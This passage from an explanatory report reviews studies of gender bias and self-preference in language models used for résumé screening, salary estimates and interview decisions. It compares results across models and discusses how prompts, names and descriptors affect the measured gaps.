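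Keita and colleagues repeated identical requests, but only for GPT-4o-mini and eight résumés. They measured the overlap between two lists of five recommended jobs by dividing the number of shared titles by the number of distinct titles across both lists. The overlap was 0.517 for two answers to the same request and 0.527 for the male and female versions. The lists for men and women therefore differed considerably, but no more than two answers to the same request.

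Leading models may also be much steadier than the small ones. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), models compared two résumés that gave the same qualifications in different words and had different signs of race or gender. The correct response was to choose neither. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose neither in 99% of cases, GPT-5 in 98% and Llama 3.1 8B in only 18%.

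Declining to choose isn't always a sign of good judgement. Llama 3.3 70B declined in 96% of these equal pairs, but when one candidate was better qualified, it chose that candidate only 72% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better candidate 94% of the time.

### Résumés that a model has reworded itself

Polishing a résumé with a chatbot may help an applicant if another chatbot reads it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés from the collection that Keita and colleagues later used. Language models wrote a new opening summary for each one, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's.

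Xu and colleagues measure the preference as

P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the human one).

After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the text, the researchers found values of 67% to 82% for the five larger models. A value of 82% means the model picked its own summary 91% of the time and the human-written one 9% of the time. In a smaller test, people compared some of the pairs, and the models kept choosing their own summaries even where people had preferred the human-written one.

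The preference was usually weaker but still present when the model only improved the wording of the applicant's own summary. This is closer to how many applicants use chatbots. However, a revised summary may also be clearer, and the adjustment for text features may not fully account for that.

The models may like model-written text in general and not specifically their own. GPT-4o, for example, tended to prefer DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two explanations using data from an earlier experiment on descriptions of products, research papers and films. The share of choices in which judge j prefers writer i's text to a human's is

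yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how appealing all judges find writer i, bⱼ is how much judge j likes model-written text, γ is the extra preference for its own, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. The estimate of γ was only 1.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.8 to 4.6. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones in 77% to 95% of cases.

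The preference is also weaker when evaluators see the full application. Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of them score the letters. When the evaluators saw only the letter, they gave the most popular writer 0.45 points more than average on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. With the CV included, the strongest preference any model had for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none. By comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points more than moderate ones on their CVs alone.

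Small preferences can still affect close decisions. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of who wrote their letters. Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists and found that applicants whose summary was written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with a human-written summary. Their simulated pools included each candidate twice, once with each kind of summary, which never happens in a real pool.

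Xu and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text reduced its preference from 82% to 61%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30%. Two coin tosses in place of the small models would have halved the original preference to 41%, so a large part of the improvement may come from adding votes that have little to do with quality.

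### Interview decisions that favour women

The salary studies suggest that language models favour men, but studies of interview decisions mostly find the opposite. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave thirteen models profiles that were identical except for the name. Each model acted as an HR manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Each judged 48,048 male-female pairs.

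Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the man gets a "yes", c the number in which only the woman does, and N the total, the gap is

(b − c) / N.

For GPT-4o-mini, b was 597 and c was 1,484, so women received a "yes" 1.85 percentage points more often than men. Nine other models also significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gap, and only GPT-3.5 favoured men, by 1.92 points.

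Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between model generations, possibly because developers changed how they train models after 2023. But GPT-3.5, which accepted 91% of all candidates, was the only model from 2023 in the study.

GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two names in 3,422 pairs, or 7.1%, but the gap was near zero because these differences were split almost evenly between men and women. Some of them may be unrelated to gender, since replacing one woman's name with another's could also change an answer.

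Castleman and colleagues found differences in the same direction when the résumés also varied in wording. When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they picked white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When the models could decline to choose, they still picked women more often than men.

### Task, prompt and cue

Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because several models appear on both sides. The table compares their interview decisions in the study by Gao and colleagues with their salary figures in the other studies. A positive gap favours men, and an asterisk again marks a gap that was not significant.

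| Model | Interview gap | Salary result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +1.92 points | higher for men (Keita and colleagues) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.85 points | higher for men with descriptors, no clear effect of identity alone (Keita and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 points | $1,594 higher for men (Born and colleagues) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.03 points* | higher for men (Born and colleagues) |
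| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 points* | higher for men (Born and colleagues) |

The task seems to matter most for the last three models. Gao and colleagues indicated gender with names, and Born and colleagues used names and pronouns, so the cues were similar. But the same models recommended higher salaries for men without favouring them for interviews.

One possible reason is that models base their answer to a salary question on what men and women earn, while an interview decision resembles the cases of discrimination that developers train models to avoid. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but Sorokovikova and colleagues found bias in both directions in the same models. The models recommended lower salaries for women, but when they graded exam answers, they accepted women's answers more often than men's wherever the user's gender made a significant difference, even when the answers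 were wrong.

A 2% gap in salary estimates and a gap of 2 percentage points in interview rates also don't measure the same amount of bias. A salary estimate can rise slightly for every man, while a yes-or-no answer changes only for candidates near the threshold.

Much of the conflict between the two studies' results for GPT-4o-mini comes from how they signalled gender. Gao and colleagues changed only the name and found a preference for women. Keita and colleagues also changed the descriptors and found higher salaries for men. When they changed only the name, title and pronouns, the model's salary estimates were slightly but not significantly lower for men than for women in both roles, which is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result.

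Other cues may have their own associations. Castleman and colleagues sometimes indicated race and gender through an award from a professional association for the candidate's group. An association for Black women and one for white men may make very different impressions, so the lower selection rate for white men may be partly due to the award.

The prompt can also change the size of a gap. When Keita and colleagues asked for a salary "based on the name only", while still giving the model the full résumé, the gap widened in eight of the ten pairs of model and role. With Mistral in the recruiter role, it grew from $2,088 to $4,846. The instruction may have led the model to use the name, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary screening. They also cite an earlier study in which acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of a hiring prompt.

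### When a descriptor is real information

The descriptors account for most of the salary gap in the experiment with mixed versions, so how to interpret the gap depends on whether they describe the same person in different words. Some clearly don't, because a technical lead and a people manager do different work. The male-coded set also included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", and a recruiter who read these phrases in a real résumé could reasonably expect more seniority and higher pay. The résumés therefore made different claims even though they listed the same work history.

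Keita and colleagues partly tested this objection by looking at pairs in which both versions contained the phrase "business leader". The male version still received more on average in all ten combinations of model and role, and the difference was significant in six, so titles don't explain the whole gap. But the versions still differed in the opening adjective, a sentence about colleagues, the name and the pronouns.

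An adjective such as "technical" or "understanding" is harder to classify. It may describe a person's strengths, but it is weak evidence when the résumés otherwise list the same skills. Recruiters could help settle the matter by reading both sets of descriptors without names and saying whether they would offer different pay, much as human readers judged TextFooler's replacements. Keita and colleagues generated the phrases with a language model and didn't have people check them.

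A model that relies on a descriptor can disadvantage women even if the descriptor is informative. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that letters of recommendation describe women in more communal terms and men in more assertive ones. If a woman and a man do the same job equally well, but writers call her "understanding" and him "decisive", a model that predicts higher salaries for "decisive" will favor the man even without using gender. The results for the mixed versions are consistent with this concern, because male-coded descriptors generally raised women's predicted salaries about as much as men's.

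Ignoring all such words would also discard useful information. A model trained to treat "technical lead" and "people manager" as synonyms would be more consistent, but it would miss the difference between the two positions even when applicants really held different ones.

Words that mean almost the same thing can also reveal gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote German résumés from 30 real job profiles, each paired with 40 names. The researchers then removed the names and merged male and female forms of the same noun. A simple classifier still correctly identified whether the name had been a man's or a woman's for 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, compared with 50% for guessing.

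The most useful clue was the word for "specialist". The models tended to use the neutral "Fachkraft" for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered alternative "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", which the researchers had merged into one form. The choice of word gives an employer no information about the applicant's skills, so a screening model should treat the words alike. Leininger and colleagues didn't test whether screening models do.
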